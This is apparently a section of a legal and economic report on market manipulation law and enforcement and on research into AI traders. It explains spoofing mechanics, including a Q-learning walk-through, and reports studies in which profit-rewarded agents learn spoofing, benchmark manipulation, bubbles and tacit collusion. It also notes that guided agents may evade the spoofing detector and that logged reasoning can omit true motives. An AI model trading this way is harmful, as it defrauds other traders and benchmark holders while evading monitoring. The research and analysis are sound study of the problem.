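The fixed sums deter small offences much better than large ones. Suppose the spoofer who made $80 in the earlier example had traded in a futures market, and the CFTC treated the offence as one violation and imposed the $206,244 maximum. A chance of punishment above about 1 in 2,600 would make the expected sanction exceed the gain. At the rate of 1 in 301 that Putniņš estimated for closing prices, the expected sanction would be about $685. A spoofer who made $1 million from one violation would face a civil penalty of at most $3 million, or about $10,000 in expectation at the same rate, so the rest of the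 deterrence would have to come from prison. These figures overstate the deterrent, because regulators rarely ask for the maximum on every order.

### Who else can be liable in the United States?

The bans apply to any "person", which includes companies but not software. Anyone who willfully helps with or causes a violation of the Commodity Exchange Act is also liable, as if they had committed it. So is anyone who controls the violator, if the CFTC proves that the controller lacked good faith or knowingly induced the violation. The Securities Exchange Act has a similar rule for controllers, but there the controller has to prove good faith.

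These provisions were written for a boss and an employee. They make one person liable for another person's violation, and if the misconduct was entirely a program's, there may be no person who broke the law.

### The European Union

The EU's Market Abuse Regulation takes a different approach. Article 15 forbids manipulation and attempted manipulation, and Article 12 defines manipulation. In the consolidated text from EUR-Lex (2024), the EU's legal database, it includes any order that "gives, or is likely to give, false or misleading signals" about supply, demand or price. This wording doesn't mention what the trader knew or wanted. Article 12 also names algorithmic and high-frequency strategies, and covers cancelling orders as well as placing them.

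A trader can avoid liability by proving both that the order had a legitimate reason and that it conformed with a practice the national regulator has formally accepted, but spoofing will not qualify for this defence.

Annex I to *Regulation (EU) No 596/2014 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014) lists signs of manipulation for regulators and firms to consider, such as orders that change the best visible prices and are cancelled before they trade. These signs alone do not prove manipulation. This protects market makers, who routinely cancel orders for legitimate reasons.

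Spreading false information, by contrast, breaches Article 12 only if the person "knew, or ought to have known" that it was false or misleading, so at least negligence is required. An AI trader that posts a false rumour could therefore leave its operator with a better defence than one that posts a false order. American law is also more lenient here, because the futures statute's ban on false market reports requires knowledge or recklessness and exempts good-faith mistakes. Article 12 also covers a trader who takes a position, publicises an opinion about it and profits from the effect without disclosing the conflict of interest, even if the opinion is not false.

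Under Article 30, each country must set its maximum administrative fine to at least €5 million for a person, and at least €15 million or 15% of annual turnover for a firm. The maximum must also be at least three times the profit from the manipulation. When a firm manipulates a market, Article 12 also applies to the individuals who took part in the decision, subject to national law.

Intent matters again in criminal law. Directive 2014/57/EU requires member states to make manipulation a crime at least when it is serious and intentional, with a maximum prison sentence of at least four years. It covers only orders that give a false signal, not those merely likely to. Member states may go further and criminalise reckless manipulation. The Directive does not bind Denmark.

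National law can also make administrative penalties depend on fault. Germany fines manipulation only if it was intentional or grossly careless. Regulators throughout the EU must consider how responsible a person was when they set the penalty, so an operator who unknowingly broke Article 15 may pay little.

### The United Kingdom

Britain kept the EU's rules when it left, including Article 15 of Regulation (EU) No 596/2014. The Financial Conduct Authority can therefore impose a civil fine for manipulation without proving intent, and there is no upper limit on the fine.

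The main criminal offence for misleading trades is in section 90 of the Financial Services Act 2012. The accused must have intended to create an impression about a market or price, and the impression must have been false or misleading. The prosecutor must also prove either that the accused meant to induce someone to trade, or that they knew the impression was misleading, or were reckless about it, while aiming at a gain or loss or knowing one was likely. The maximum sentence rose from seven years to ten in November 2021.

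### The rules side by side

| Rule | Conduct | State of mind | Who can be liable | Maximum penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US Securities Exchange Act, section 9(a)(2) | Series of transactions that creates activity or moves a price | Purpose of inducing others to trade | Trader; controller who cannot show good faith | Civil: $236,451 (person), $1,182,251 (firm), or the gain. Criminal, if willful: 20 years and $5 million; $25 million for a firm |
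| US section 10(b) and Rule 10b-5 | Manipulative or deceptive device | Intent; recklessness in most courts | As above | As above |
| US Commodity Exchange Act, section 4c(a)(5)(C) | Spoofing | Intent to cancel when placing the order | Trader; willful helper; controller who lacked good faith | Civil: $206,244 (agency), $227,220 (court), or triple the gain. Criminal, if knowing: 10 years and $1 million |
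| US general manipulation offence and Rule 180.2 | Causing an artificial price, or attempting to | Specific intent | As for spoofing | Civil: $1,487,712 or triple the gain. Criminal: 10 years and $1 million |
| US Rule 180.1 | Manipulative device, fraud or misleading statement | Intent or recklessness | As for spoofing | Civil: as for Rule 180.2. Criminal, if willful: 10 years and $1 million |
| EU Regulation, Articles 12, 15 and 30 | Order that gives, or is likely to give, a false signal | None in the text; some countries add fault | Trader; individuals who took part in a firm's decision | Set nationally: at least €5 million (person); €15 million or 15% of turnover (firm); three times the profit |
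| EU Directive 2014/57/EU | Serious manipulation | Intent | People and firms | Set nationally: at least 4 years in prison |
| UK version of the Regulation | As in the EU | None in the text | As in the EU | Unlimited fine |
| UK Financial Services Act 2012, section 90 | Creating a misleading impression | Intent to create the impression, plus a further mental element | People and firms | 10 years and an unlimited fine |

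None of these provisions mentions AI. In December 2024 the CFTC's staff reminded firms that their existing duties apply whatever technology they use. An EU reform that took effect the same month amended the rules on inside information but not Article 12's definition of manipulation. Rule 10b-5 still had no AI provision in June 2026.

### An operator who did not know

Nadia gives a learning agent $50,000 and tells it to make money. Its training rewarded only profit. Over three weeks, it places 400 large sell orders, buying a small amount when the price dips and canceling each large order within a second. It does the reverse to sell. It makes about $80 each time, for a total of $32,000. Nadia, who has never heard of spoofing, looks at the balance every Friday and is pleased.

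If she trades on a European or British share market, she has plainly breached the civil ban. The orders were likely to give a false signal about supply and demand, they came from her account, and no accepted market practice covers them. Her ignorance might reduce the fine, and in Germany it might prevent one.

Nadia committed no crime under either American statute, the EU Directive or section 90, because she did not intend, know about or willfully do any of this. A civil charge under section 9(a)(2) would also fail, because she had no purpose of inducing anyone to trade. So would one for the general futures offence, which requires specific intent to create an artificial price.

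Whether the American spoofing ban applies here is disputed. The agent's behaviour looks exactly like spoofing, and a language-model agent may even have written down a plan to cancel the order before it traded. But the ban applies to persons, and Nadia never formed that plan. The CFTC could cite a clause in the Commodity Exchange Act that treats the acts of an agent working for someone as that person's own. However, Congress wrote the clause with human agents in mind, and it is easier to attribute an act to Nadia than an intention that no human had. Nadia has the better argument, based on the wording of the ban and the CFTC's own guidance.

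Liability under Rules 180.1 and 10b-5 depends on whether whoever deployed the agent was reckless. An amateur who connected a popular AI agent to a brokerage account probably was not, because recklessness requires a danger that is known or obvious. A professional firm that released the same agent without testing it for spoofing would have a much weaker defence, since trading firms have known for years that software can spoof.

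Suppose that after a week the broker emails Nadia, warning her that her account keeps cancelling large orders and explaining why that may be illegal. She reads the email and lets the agent continue. Recklessness is then easy to prove, and a prosecutor could argue that she also intends the cancellations, because she knows they will happen and wants the profit. An operator who never opens such emails is harder to charge with intent, although deliberately avoiding the truth can count as knowledge in American criminal law. The American rules therefore give operators some reason not to look too closely at how their agents make money, while the European ban gives them much less.

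## How has spoofing by software been punished?

In every major case of manipulation by software so far, a person had chosen the strategy, so investigators could look for evidence of that person's intent. They usually found it in design instructions, messages and testimony, but the search usually took years.

### Michael Coscia's two programs

In 2015 Michael Coscia, a futures trader, became the first person an American jury convicted of spoofing. For about ten weeks from August 2011 he had used two programs, Flash Trader and Quote Trader, which he had commissioned from a programmer named Jeremiah Park. The appeal opinion by Ripple (2017), in *USA v. Michael Coscia*, describes one round of trading in copper futures:

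1. Coscia's software placed a small order to sell five contracts at $3.2755 a pound, above the market price.
2. It then placed large buy orders at $3.2740, $3.2745 and $3.2750. The price rose and the small order traded.
3. It placed a small order to buy five contracts at $3.2750, and large sell orders for a total of 184 contracts at $3.2770 and $3.2765.
4. The price fell, the small order traded, and the software cancelled the large orders.

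This took about two-thirds of a second. A standard copper contract covers 25,000 pounds, so Coscia made $62.50. He did the same thing tens of thousands of times, with more than 450,000 large orders, and made $1.4 million.

Coscia argued that his orders were real because anyone could have traded with them while they were open. The prosecutors therefore had to prove that he meant to cancel the large orders when he placed them. Park testified that Coscia had asked for something that would act "like a decoy" and "pump" the market. The software cancelled a large order after a set time, usually measured in milliseconds, when the small order had traded, or when the large order began to trade.

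The trading records matched this account. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, 36% of Coscia's small orders were filled, but only 0.08% of his large ones were. He left 0.57% of his large orders open for more than a second, compared with 65% for other high-frequency traders. When CFTC lawyers asked him before the trial why only the large orders had these cancellation rules, he replied, "That's just how it was programmed."

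Coscia had already settled with the CFTC for $2.8 million in 2013. After his conviction, the court sentenced him to three years in prison. On appeal, he argued that high-frequency traders cancel 98% of their orders, so nothing concrete distinguished him from the rest. The Seventh Circuit rejected this argument in August 2017, six years after the trading began. The judges reasoned that a lawful trader may plan to cancel an order if something changes, but Coscia never wanted his large orders to trade. They added that although no single piece of evidence necessarily proved this, a jury could easily infer it from all the evidence together.

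### Navinder Sarao and his programmer

Navinder Sarao traded futures on the S&P 500 share index from his home in London. His main program placed several large sell orders slightly above the market price. When the price fell, the program moved the orders down with it, keeping them close enough for other traders to see but too far away to trade, according to the National Law Review. Sarao usually ran the program for a few minutes, then cancelled the orders and traded at the lower price.

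On 6 May 2010 Sarao ran the program for more than four hours. According to the trade publication Hedgeweek, it changed its orders over 81,000 times that day, and at their peak they made up 20% to 29% of all the sell orders in the market. That afternoon the Dow Jones index briefly fell by about 1,000 points, in what became known as the flash crash. The CFTC (2016) concluded that Sarao had contributed to an extreme imbalance of orders, which contributed to the crash. He was probably not the main cause. The regulators' first full report, in 2010, emphasised a large automated sale by a mutual fund and did not mention him.

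The exchange had questioned Sarao's orders as early as 2009, but he carried on for years. British police arrested him in April 2015, after another trader studied old order data and tipped off the CFTC. Sarao was extradited in November 2016 and pleaded guilty two days later to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud. According to the CFTC (2016), he also admitted in a civil settlement that he had manipulated the market on at least 12 days and tried to do so tens of thousands of times.

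Sarao agreed to give up $12.9 million in profits, and the CFTC settlement added a penalty of about $25.7 million. Fortune (2016) reported that the sentencing guidelines called for 78 to 97 months in prison. But he helped prosecutors identify other cheats, and in January 2020 the judge sentenced him to one year of home detention, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020). He had already spent four months in a London jail.

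Prosecutors also charged Jitesh Thakkar, whose company had written another program for Sarao. Exchanges commonly fill orders at the same price on a first-come, first-served basis. Thakkar's program had a "back-of-the-book" function that kept Sarao's large orders last in the queue, so they were less likely to trade before he could cancel them. The law firm Perkins Coie reports that Sarao made over $1 million on spoofed trades with the program and paid Thakkar's company $24,200 for it.

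The trial, in 2019, depended on whether Thakkar knew what Sarao would do with the software. The two had never met in person, Thakkar received no share of the profits, and he maintained that Sarao had told him only that he wanted to keep his orders at the back of the queue. Nobody could show that Sarao had asked Thakkar for a decoy, whereas Park could testify that Coscia had asked for one. The judge called the case "thin", according to BloombergQuint's *Spoofing Mistrial Shows the Limit of Dodd-Frank on Fake Trade Orders*, and threw out the conspiracy charge partway through because there was no evidence of an agreement between the two men. The jury split 10 to 2 in Thakkar's favour on the remaining charges. The government then decided not to try him again, as Perkins Coie's *DOJ Abandons "Secondary" Spoofing Case* (2019) describes.

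### Athena and JPMorgan

Athena Capital Research, a small high-frequency trading firm in New York, manipulated closing prices with real trades. Ten minutes before the close, the Nasdaq exchange published the imbalance between buy and sell orders for each stock's closing auction. If buy orders exceeded sell orders, for example, Athena would commit to selling shares in the auction, then buy them in the last two seconds of ordinary trading. Its purchases raised the closing price it would receive in the auction. According to the law-firm commentary on JD Supra, Athena's trades made up about 70% of Nasdaq trading in the affected stocks just before the close.

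Athena called the program Gravy, and the SEC (2014) found that the firm used it on almost every trading day for six months in 2009. The SEC described the case as its first for manipulation by high-frequency trading. Large trades near the close are often legitimate, so internal messages were important evidence of the firm's aim. ThinkAdvisor (2014) reported that Athena's staff knew the program moved prices and called this "owning the game" in their emails. The firm paid $1 million in October 2014, nearly five years after the trading stopped, without admitting or denying the findings.

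JPMorgan's case was much larger, though its traders spoofed mostly by hand. In September 2020 the bank agreed to pay $920 million, the largest sum the CFTC had ever obtained for spoofing. This included a penalty of $436 million, $312 million to compensate victims and $172 million in surrendered profits. From at least 2008 to 2016, traders in precious metals and US Treasury futures had placed hundreds of thousands of orders they meant to cancel. When prosecutors tried members of the metals desk in 2022, they used chat messages and the testimony of former colleagues who had pleaded guilty. The jury convicted Michael Nowak, who had run the desk, and Gregg Smith, its leading gold trader. In 2023 a judge sentenced Nowak to a year and a day in prison and Smith to two years.

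### Jane Street in India

On 3 July 2025 the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) accused the trading firm Jane Street of manipulating an index of Indian bank shares. SEBI alleged that the firm bought bank shares and futures heavily in the morning, which raised the index, while building a much larger position in options that would gain if the index fell. The firm then allegedly sold the shares and futures later in the day. On 17 January 2024, by SEBI's account, Jane Street lost about ₹620 million on shares and futures and made about ₹7.35 billion on options.

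Pushing a price was expensive here, as Hanson's argument predicts, but the options more than covered the cost.

SEBI barred Jane Street from Indian markets until it deposited ₹4,843 crore (about $570 million), the amount of the alleged unlawful gains. The firm made the deposit within weeks, and SEBI lifted the ban. Jane Street denies manipulation and has described the trades as ordinary arbitrage that profited from a gap between the prices of the options and the shares.

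SEBI might have noticed Jane Street's trades much later if the firm had not sued a rival, Millennium, in April 2024 for poaching traders who ran a secret and very profitable Indian options strategy. *Sebi unravels Jane Street’s ‘sinister’ trades* reports that the lawsuit and the press coverage attracted SEBI's attention, and that Jane Street disregarded warnings in February 2025.

Jane Street appealed, and the case has since been delayed by a dispute over what evidence the firm may see. In September 2026 it told the Securities Appellate Tribunal that surveillance reports by the National Stock Exchange had found no manipulation, according to Kochuveedan's *Jane Street tells SAT Sebi, NSE probes found no evidence of manipulation* (2026). It also wanted full order logs, including the other side of each trade. SEBI replied that this was an "absurd" amount of data and that the firm was trying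 to delay the investigation, according to VCCircle's *Jane Street trying to delay probe, seeking ‘absurd’ amount of data* (2026).

The tribunal heard the arguments and said on 21 October 2026 that it would rule on the documents later, according to Business Standard's *Jane Street appeal* (2026). SEBI said the matter was still under investigation. More than fifteen months after SEBI's order, nobody had decided whether Jane Street broke the law.

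### Avraham Eisenberg and Mango Markets

Mango Markets was a crypto exchange that ran on published code and let users borrow against their holdings. In October 2022, Avraham Eisenberg used two accounts to trade contracts on the exchange's token, MNGO, with himself. He also bought MNGO on other exchanges to drive up its price. His contracts were soon worth enough on paper for him to borrow and withdraw about $110 million in other cryptocurrencies. He publicly called this a legal and profitable trading strategy.

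American authorities arrested him that December. In 2024 a New York jury convicted him of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud. On 23 May 2025 the trial judge, Arun Subramanian, overturned all three convictions.

According to Beville and Rahill (2025), the court found that Eisenberg had manipulated the price of MNGO, but the prosecutors had not proved that any part of the offence took place in the New York district where they tried him. Eisenberg had been in Puerto Rico. The wire-fraud charge failed because it required a false statement, and in the judge's view Eisenberg had made none, since Mango had no terms of service and its software valued his collateral at the current market price.

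The judge also did not accept that code determines what is legal. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) notes that the judge assessed the trades on other exchanges by their effect on the wider market, not by what Mango's software allowed.

The government appealed Eisenberg's acquittal. He is serving four years for an unrelated crime. In a brief of 22 December 2025, described in DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*, prosecutors argued that the word "borrow" itself implies a promise to repay and that Mango's user guide set out a borrower's obligations. They compared Mango's code to the programs banks use to approve loans. If the ruling stands, a trader who deceives only a program may be harder to convict of wire fraud than one who lies to a person.

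### Has enforcement risen or fallen?

American prosecutors were slow to use the 2010 spoofing ban. By August 2017 they had brought at least two spoofing cases besides Coscia's, according to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb (2017). One was against Sarao, and another was against Aleksandr Milrud, a Canadian who had recruited overseas traders to spoof share markets.

Enforcement then picked up. In January 2018 American authorities announced cases against three banks and several traders on a single day, and the CFTC counted 26 manipulation and spoofing actions in the year to September 2018. Its total enforcement actions peaked at 113 in 2020, the year of the JPMorgan settlement, and fell to 58 in 2024. These totals are only a rough guide to spoofing because they include a lot of ordinary fraud. Still, American enforcement was probably weaker by the mid-2020s than at its peak, and the Thakkar and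 Eisenberg cases gave prosecutors reasons to be more cautious.

India has recently moved the other way. On 19 August 2026, SEBI blocked two traders over suspicious orders placed six days earlier in a closing auction, according to Business Today's *SEBI flags prima facie manipulation in Sensex closing auction session* (2026). In September it acted against another pair, who had allegedly used futures trades to distort the prices of smaller shares and profit on options. The New Indian Express' headline, *SEBI cracks down on two 'desi' Jane Street for F&O manipulation* (2026), shows how well known the earlier Jane Street case had become. A regulator can freeze an account within a week, but these were interim orders, and Jane Street's appeal suggests that a final decision may take much longer.

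### How large was the expected sanction?

For the three American cases with a known gain and a large payment, the gain divided by the total payment is the lowest probability of punishment at which the money alone would deter a risk-neutral trader.

| Case | Conduct | Main outcomes | Gain | Total payment | Chance needed to deter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coscia | 2011 | CFTC settlement 2013, conviction 2015 | $1.4 million | $2.8 million | 50% |
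| Sarao | 2009–2015 | Guilty plea 2016, sentence 2020 | $12.9 million | $38.6 million | 33% |
| JPMorgan | 2008–2016 | Settlement 2020 | $172 million | $920 million | 19% |

The payments include returned profit but leave out prison, trading bans, legal costs and smaller fines from other authorities. For an individual, prison is probably most of the deterrent. If only 1 manipulator in 301 were punished, the rate Putniņš estimated for manipulation of closing prices, Coscia's scheme would have been profitable on average unless the whole sanction was as bad for him as losing more than $420 million.

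That rate is surely too low for someone who spoofs all day, because each extra trade adds to the evidence. While Coscia was using his software, he made 96% of all cancellations in Brent oil futures on the Intercontinental Exchange, which was hard to miss. But people who spoofed less often, or varied the size of their orders, may well have escaped notice, and several investigations depended on luck. Sarao had been spoofing for years before another trader reported him, and Jane Street drew attention to itself.

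Delay weakens the threat further. For someone who discounts the future at 10% a year, a fine due in five years counts for 62% as much as the same fine today. Coscia waited about four years for a verdict, Athena's case took about five years from start to settlement, and Sarao was sentenced more than a decade after he began spoofing. A person at least has those years to worry about arrest, whereas an operator could replace an AI trader many times in the same period.

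### What would prove intent if a model found the strategy?

Prosecutors in these cases had trading records, but they also relied heavily on what people had written or said. Much of that evidence would not exist if an operator had asked a trading model only to make a profit and the model had discovered spoofing on its own.

| Evidence | Where it mattered | If a model found the strategy itself |
| --- | --- | --- |
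| Instructions to a programmer | Coscia | A prompt or a scoring rule, which might mention only profit |
| The programmer's testimony | Coscia | Engineers could describe the training, but not a request to spoof |
| Messages between colleagues | Athena, JPMorgan | Possibly messages about the results, or between agents |
| Testimony of accomplices | JPMorgan | None, unless somebody noticed and joined in |
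| The trader's own explanation | Coscia, Sarao | A language model's written reasoning, if someone kept it |
| Orders, trades and cancellations | All | The same records |

Patterns of orders would still be strong evidence of what the software did, and Coscia's fill rates would look just as suspicious if a model had produced them. Coscia answered that his software was simply programmed that way, and the jury had good reason to disbelieve him. But an operator who had never thought about cancellations might give the same answer truthfully.

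A language-model agent can leave records that no human trader does. A complete log would contain the operator's instructions, the data the model saw, each order it sent and any reasoning it wrote beforehand. If the model wrote that it would place a large order to frighten sellers and then cancel it, investigators would have time-stamped evidence similar to Park's testimony. They should treat the log with some caution, because researchers have found that models' written reasoning can leave out what actually influenced their answers. A log with no mention of spoofing would therefore not show that the agent was trading honestly.

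An agent trained by reinforcement learning usually writes no reasoning, but investigators with a saved copy could run it thousands of times in a simulated market, changing only whether its large order is about to trade. If the agent cancels 99% of the orders that are about to trade and leaves most of the others open, it has in effect learned the rule that Coscia asked Park to write. Investigators could not have tested Coscia this way. The test would also work on language models, but only if somebody had kept the exact version of the model, its instructions and its tools.

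All of this evidence is about the agent, and American prosecutors would still have to connect it to a person's state of mind. Thakkar's trial shows how hard that can be, even when the developer wrote a function plainly useful for spoofing. The most useful records might therefore show what the operator learned after trading began, such as alerts the operator dismissed or a decision to give the agent more money after reading its log.

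The law firm Ropes & Gray advises financial institutions to document what the users of AI trading tools intend and to audit the tools' trading regularly. Clear instructions not to manipulate would help an honest firm defend itself, but a dishonest firm could write the same instructions and ignore the results. An audit is harder to misuse in this way, because if it finds spoofing and the firm lets the agent continue, there is proof that the firm knew. Prosecutors could not find such proof against Thakkar.

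## Do AI traders manipulate markets without being told to?

AI traders often manipulate simulated markets without being told to. Several researchers have rewarded a learning program only for profit and found that it settled on a strategy very like spoofing or benchmark manipulation. There is less evidence on language models, and the major enforcement cases so far all concern strategies that people chose.

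### How a reward for profit can lead to spoofing

Many of these experiments use Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. The program keeps a score for every action in every situation, which estimates how much profit will eventually follow. After each action it updates the score:

new score = old score + α × (reward + best score in the next situation − old score)

Here α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the newest experience gets. The program usually takes the action with the highest score but sometimes tries another at random.

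Suppose a program holds 1,000 shares that it bought at $10.00, which is still the market price. All scores start at zero, α is 0.5, and placing a large order costs $1.

1. Selling at once makes no profit, so its score stays at zero.
2. At random, the program places a large buy order just below the market price. This costs $1 and earns nothing yet, so its score drops to −$0.50. But other traders see the order and raise their bids, and the program sells its shares 3 cents higher, for a profit of $30. The score for selling after a rise goes up to $15.
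3. The next time the program happens to try the large order, it leads to a situation worth $15. The order's score jumps to $6.75, which beats selling at once. The program now places the order whenever it holds shares, and the score climbs towards $29.
4. If the large order stays open after the sale, somebody may fill it just before the price falls back. Cancelling avoids that loss, so cancelling gets the higher score.

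The program now spoofs, although nothing in its table refers to other traders or to deceiving them. It learned to do this because its orders moved the price and because it happened to try the right sequence more than once. If either condition had been missing, it would have kept selling immediately.

### A trader that discovered spoofing

Researchers built manipulation into early simulations. Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard (2015), in *Learning Unfair Trading*, modelled spoofing as a reinforcement-learning problem, and Wang and Wellman, in *Spoofing the Limit Order Book*, tested false orders on simulated traders who used the order book to predict prices. Byrd (2022), in *Learning Not to Spoof*, instead asked whether an honest developer could create a spoofer by accident.

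Byrd's simulated market had 500 traders who quoted prices at random around a private valuation, 500 who bought or sold when the price differed from their own valuation, and ten fast traders who predicted short-term moves from the order book. The learning agent could buy at the market price, place buy orders slightly below it, sell, cancel, refresh its orders or do nothing. Its reward was the profit on each completed trade, minus a small charge for every message to the exchange. It trained for ten simulated days and then traded for ten more, and Byrd repeated this ten times.

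To measure spoofing, Byrd trained a neural network on orders from a purpose-built spoofing program. The network took a trader's last 20 actions as input and produced a score between 0 and 1.

| Trader | Average daily profit | Spoofing score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed honest rules | $517 | 0.000 |
| Fixed spoofing rules | $48,627 | 0.842 |
| Learner that could only buy at market, sell or wait | $405 | 0.000 |
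| Learner with every action | $61,764 | 0.755 |
| Every action, with less reward for profits that looked like spoofing | $19,987 | 0.072 |
| Every action, with suspicious actions made less likely | $21,871 | 0.043 |

The learner that could take every action earned more than the fixed spoofing rules but less than the program written to train the detector, which made about $89,000 a day. With a better choice of order size, the learner made about $121,000. It also had rare but very large losses, probably when someone filled its fake orders.

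The victims were the fast traders, who each lost about $757,000 a day on average, except for the one with the quickest connection. Nearly all of that money went to the thousand slower traders, not to the spoofer. The slower traders are the counterparts of Ana and Ben, who lost money in the earlier example. Byrd suggests that they gained here because the fast traders had been exploiting them and no longer could.

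The guided agents in the last two rows of the table may well have misled the fast traders in a way the detector did not recognise. Both agents had low spoofing scores, but they made about forty times as much as the honest rules, and most of the fast traders still lost around $85,000 a day each, compared with less than $2,000 when the agent was honest. Byrd acknowledges that the method can discourage only what the detector can recognise.

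The experiment also made spoofing fairly easy for the agent to discover. The agent had only six actions, Byrd had checked beforehand that they could be combined into a profitable spoofing strategy, and the agent had the fastest connection in the market. The experiment shows that spoofing can emerge by accident, but not how often that would happen.

*Spoofing and Manipulating Order Books with Learning Algorithms* (2023), by Álvaro Cartea, Patrick Chang and Gabriel García-Arenas, models a market maker that trades with a learning algorithm. In the model, an algorithm that tolerated more risk from holding shares learned to manipulate the order book more often, both to return its holdings to a target level and to complete more round trips of buying and selling. The manipulation was spoofing when the market maker preferred that its misleading orders not be filled. Using Nasdaq order-book data,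 the researchers concluded that real market conditions were favourable for an algorithm to learn such manipulation.

### Paying to move a benchmark

An agent can also learn to manipulate a price with real trades. Suppose it holds a contract that gains $100,000 for every dollar a benchmark rises. It buys 10,000 shares, which raises the benchmark by 10 cents, and overpays by at most 10 cents a share. The contract gains $10,000 and the trades lose at most $1,000. If the agent is scored on its whole portfolio, it is rewarded for these trades, even though they would look like a mistake on their own.

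Michael Barr, Gabriel Rauterberg, Megan Shearer and Michael Wellman built such a market for the work behind *The Coming Failure of Manipulation Law?* Their benchmark was the average price of all trades, weighted by trade size. Rauterberg (2025) explains in *How Artificial Intelligence Will Shape Securities Regulation* that the team rewarded its algorithms only for total profit. The team independently trained two kinds of algorithm, one choosing from a short list of actions and the other from a continuous range. Both learned to trade heavily at a loss and more than make up for it with gains on the contract. Rauterberg writes that this would plausibly have been unlawful manipulation if a person had done it deliberately.

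The other traders in the market gained as a group because the manipulator traded with them at prices that were bad for the manipulator, so they had little reason to complain. The losers were people outside the market who held contracts tied to the benchmark, on the opposite side from the manipulator. Sarao's spoofing came to light because another trader studied the order data, and nobody in this market would have had a reason to do that.

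In *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark* (Shearer and Rauterberg, 2022), the background traders followed very simple strategies and had no stake in the benchmark, which probably made the manipulation cheaper. On a busy exchange, the informed traders in Hanson's argument would make it more expensive.

### Creating bubbles for trend followers

Some investors buy because a price has been rising. *Positive Feedback Investment Strategies and Destabilizing Rational Speculation* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues) showed that a rational speculator may profit by buying before these investors do, which pushes the price further from its true value.

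Mizuta (2020), in *Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?*, found that a program could discover market manipulation without any theory. The program used a genetic algorithm to search for profitable fixed lists of 800 actions, where each action was to buy one share, sell one share or do nothing. It tested 10,000 lists in a simulated market with 900 other traders, kept the 400 most profitable, and replaced the others with new lists made by recombining and altering those 400. It repeated this process for 1,500 generations.

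In the winning list, the program bought heavily early on, and the price rose. The simulated traders expected recent trends to continue, so they kept pushing the price up after the program slowed its buying. The program then sold to them at the higher price.

Mizuta also ran the search on fixed prices that the program's trades could not affect, as in an ordinary test on past data. In that case, the program simply bought shares while they were below their true value. A program can't learn to move prices if its orders never move them in training, so whether it learns to manipulate depends partly on the training method.

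This result is narrow because Mizuta ran the whole search only once, and every candidate faced the same traders making the same random choices. The winning list was therefore closer to a solution for that one market than to a strategy that would work in another. The market also favoured bubbles, since the weight a trader gave to past price changes could be up to 100 times the largest weight on true value.

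Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji have since obtained bubbles from reinforcement learners that were not limited to one fixed sequence of trades. Dou (2026), in *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, describes a market with trend followers, arbitrageurs with limited money, and a few informed speculators. The speculators' programs had an explicit planning module, which accounts for how a trade now will change later opportunities. When trend following was strong, the programs learned to buy together, let the trend followers raise the price further, and then sell together. They could also do the reverse, driving the price down. Nobody had told them to cooperate, and they could not communicate.

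This kind of cooperation is hard to maintain, even for people. Once a bubble is large, each speculator wants to sell before the others do. If one refuses to join at the start, no bubble forms, so the others have little way to punish the defector. The programs overcame these problems by using strategies triggered by price changes. Goldstein (2026) shows the outcome as a bubble followed by a crash-like reversal in slides for a European Central Bank forum.

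Knowledge at Wharton covered the work for a wider audience in October in *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026). A theoretical paper, *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (2026), derives a similar amplification of trend followers on exchanges where a formula sets the price, as many crypto exchanges do. AI traders can also be trend followers. In *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026), language-model traders extrapolated recent price changes and produced bubbles when trading with one another.

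### Learning to hold back

Traders can also profit together by trading less. If two traders both know that a share is underpriced, each wants to buy it, but their buying raises the price and uses up the profit.

Tran and Yu (2026) use a standard model of this situation in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, and the traders' payoffs can be worked out from it. If each trader earns $100 when they compete, each earns $112.50 when both trade only three-quarters as much. But if only one holds back and the other trades whatever quantity earns it the most, the one holding back earns about $84 and the cheat about $127. Two human traders could secretly agree to hold back, but each would be tempted to break the agreement unless the other could retaliate.

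In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) put Q-learners into a market of this type. The Q-learners consistently earned more than competition would have allowed, without any agreement or communication. Goldstein attributes this to two mechanisms, which depend on how much random trading there is.

With little random trading, a surprising price is a good sign that somebody has traded too much. The programs learned to hold back until the price moved too far and then to trade aggressively, which punishes whichever program traded too much. With a lot of random trading, they cooperated by mistake, because a large order sometimes coincided with bad luck and got a low score. The program then stopped placing large orders and never learned that they were profitable on average. Goldstein's slides label the first mechanism "artificial intelligence"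 and the second "artificial stupidity". Both make the market less liquid and its prices less informative.

Tran and Yu tested whether punishment sustains such profits. They copied a market while it was running, forced one trader in the copy to cheat for a single period, and compared how its rival behaved in the two versions. If the rival does not react and the cheating is profitable, no punishment is deterring the traders from cheating.

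Their Q-learners closed 86% of the gap between competition and a perfect cartel, yet when one cheated, its rival did not react at all, and the cheater gained 23% of a period's competitive profit. With less random trading, the rival did react, but too weakly to make cheating unprofitable. These results support the account of cooperation by mistake. They also cast some doubt on how well the punishment strategies deter cheating, though a single setting with less random trading can't settle that. The same kind of learner did punish cheating when the researchers put it in a game where two firms set prices.

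The language models showed no clear sign of forming a trading cartel either. GPT-5.5, told to maximise its total profit and allowed to reason first, traded almost exactly as theory predicts for competing traders. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, did not adjust its orders to the market, so it looked like a cartel member when there was a lot of random trading and extremely competitive when there was little. After reinforcement learning against copies of itself, Qwen3-0.6B sometimes learned to order exactly the number it saw in its prompt. This happened to earn cartel-sized profits, but the model traded the same way when it had no rival.

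In the price-setting game, training could teach a model to punish a rival's price cuts. Qwen3-0.6B trained against a rival that kept undercutting it and learned to match the cuts, which made a 10% cut unprofitable in four of nine runs. It never learned to wage the longer price war that would have stopped its training rival, because it almost never tried one. Most of the untrained models that wrote about price wars never started one.

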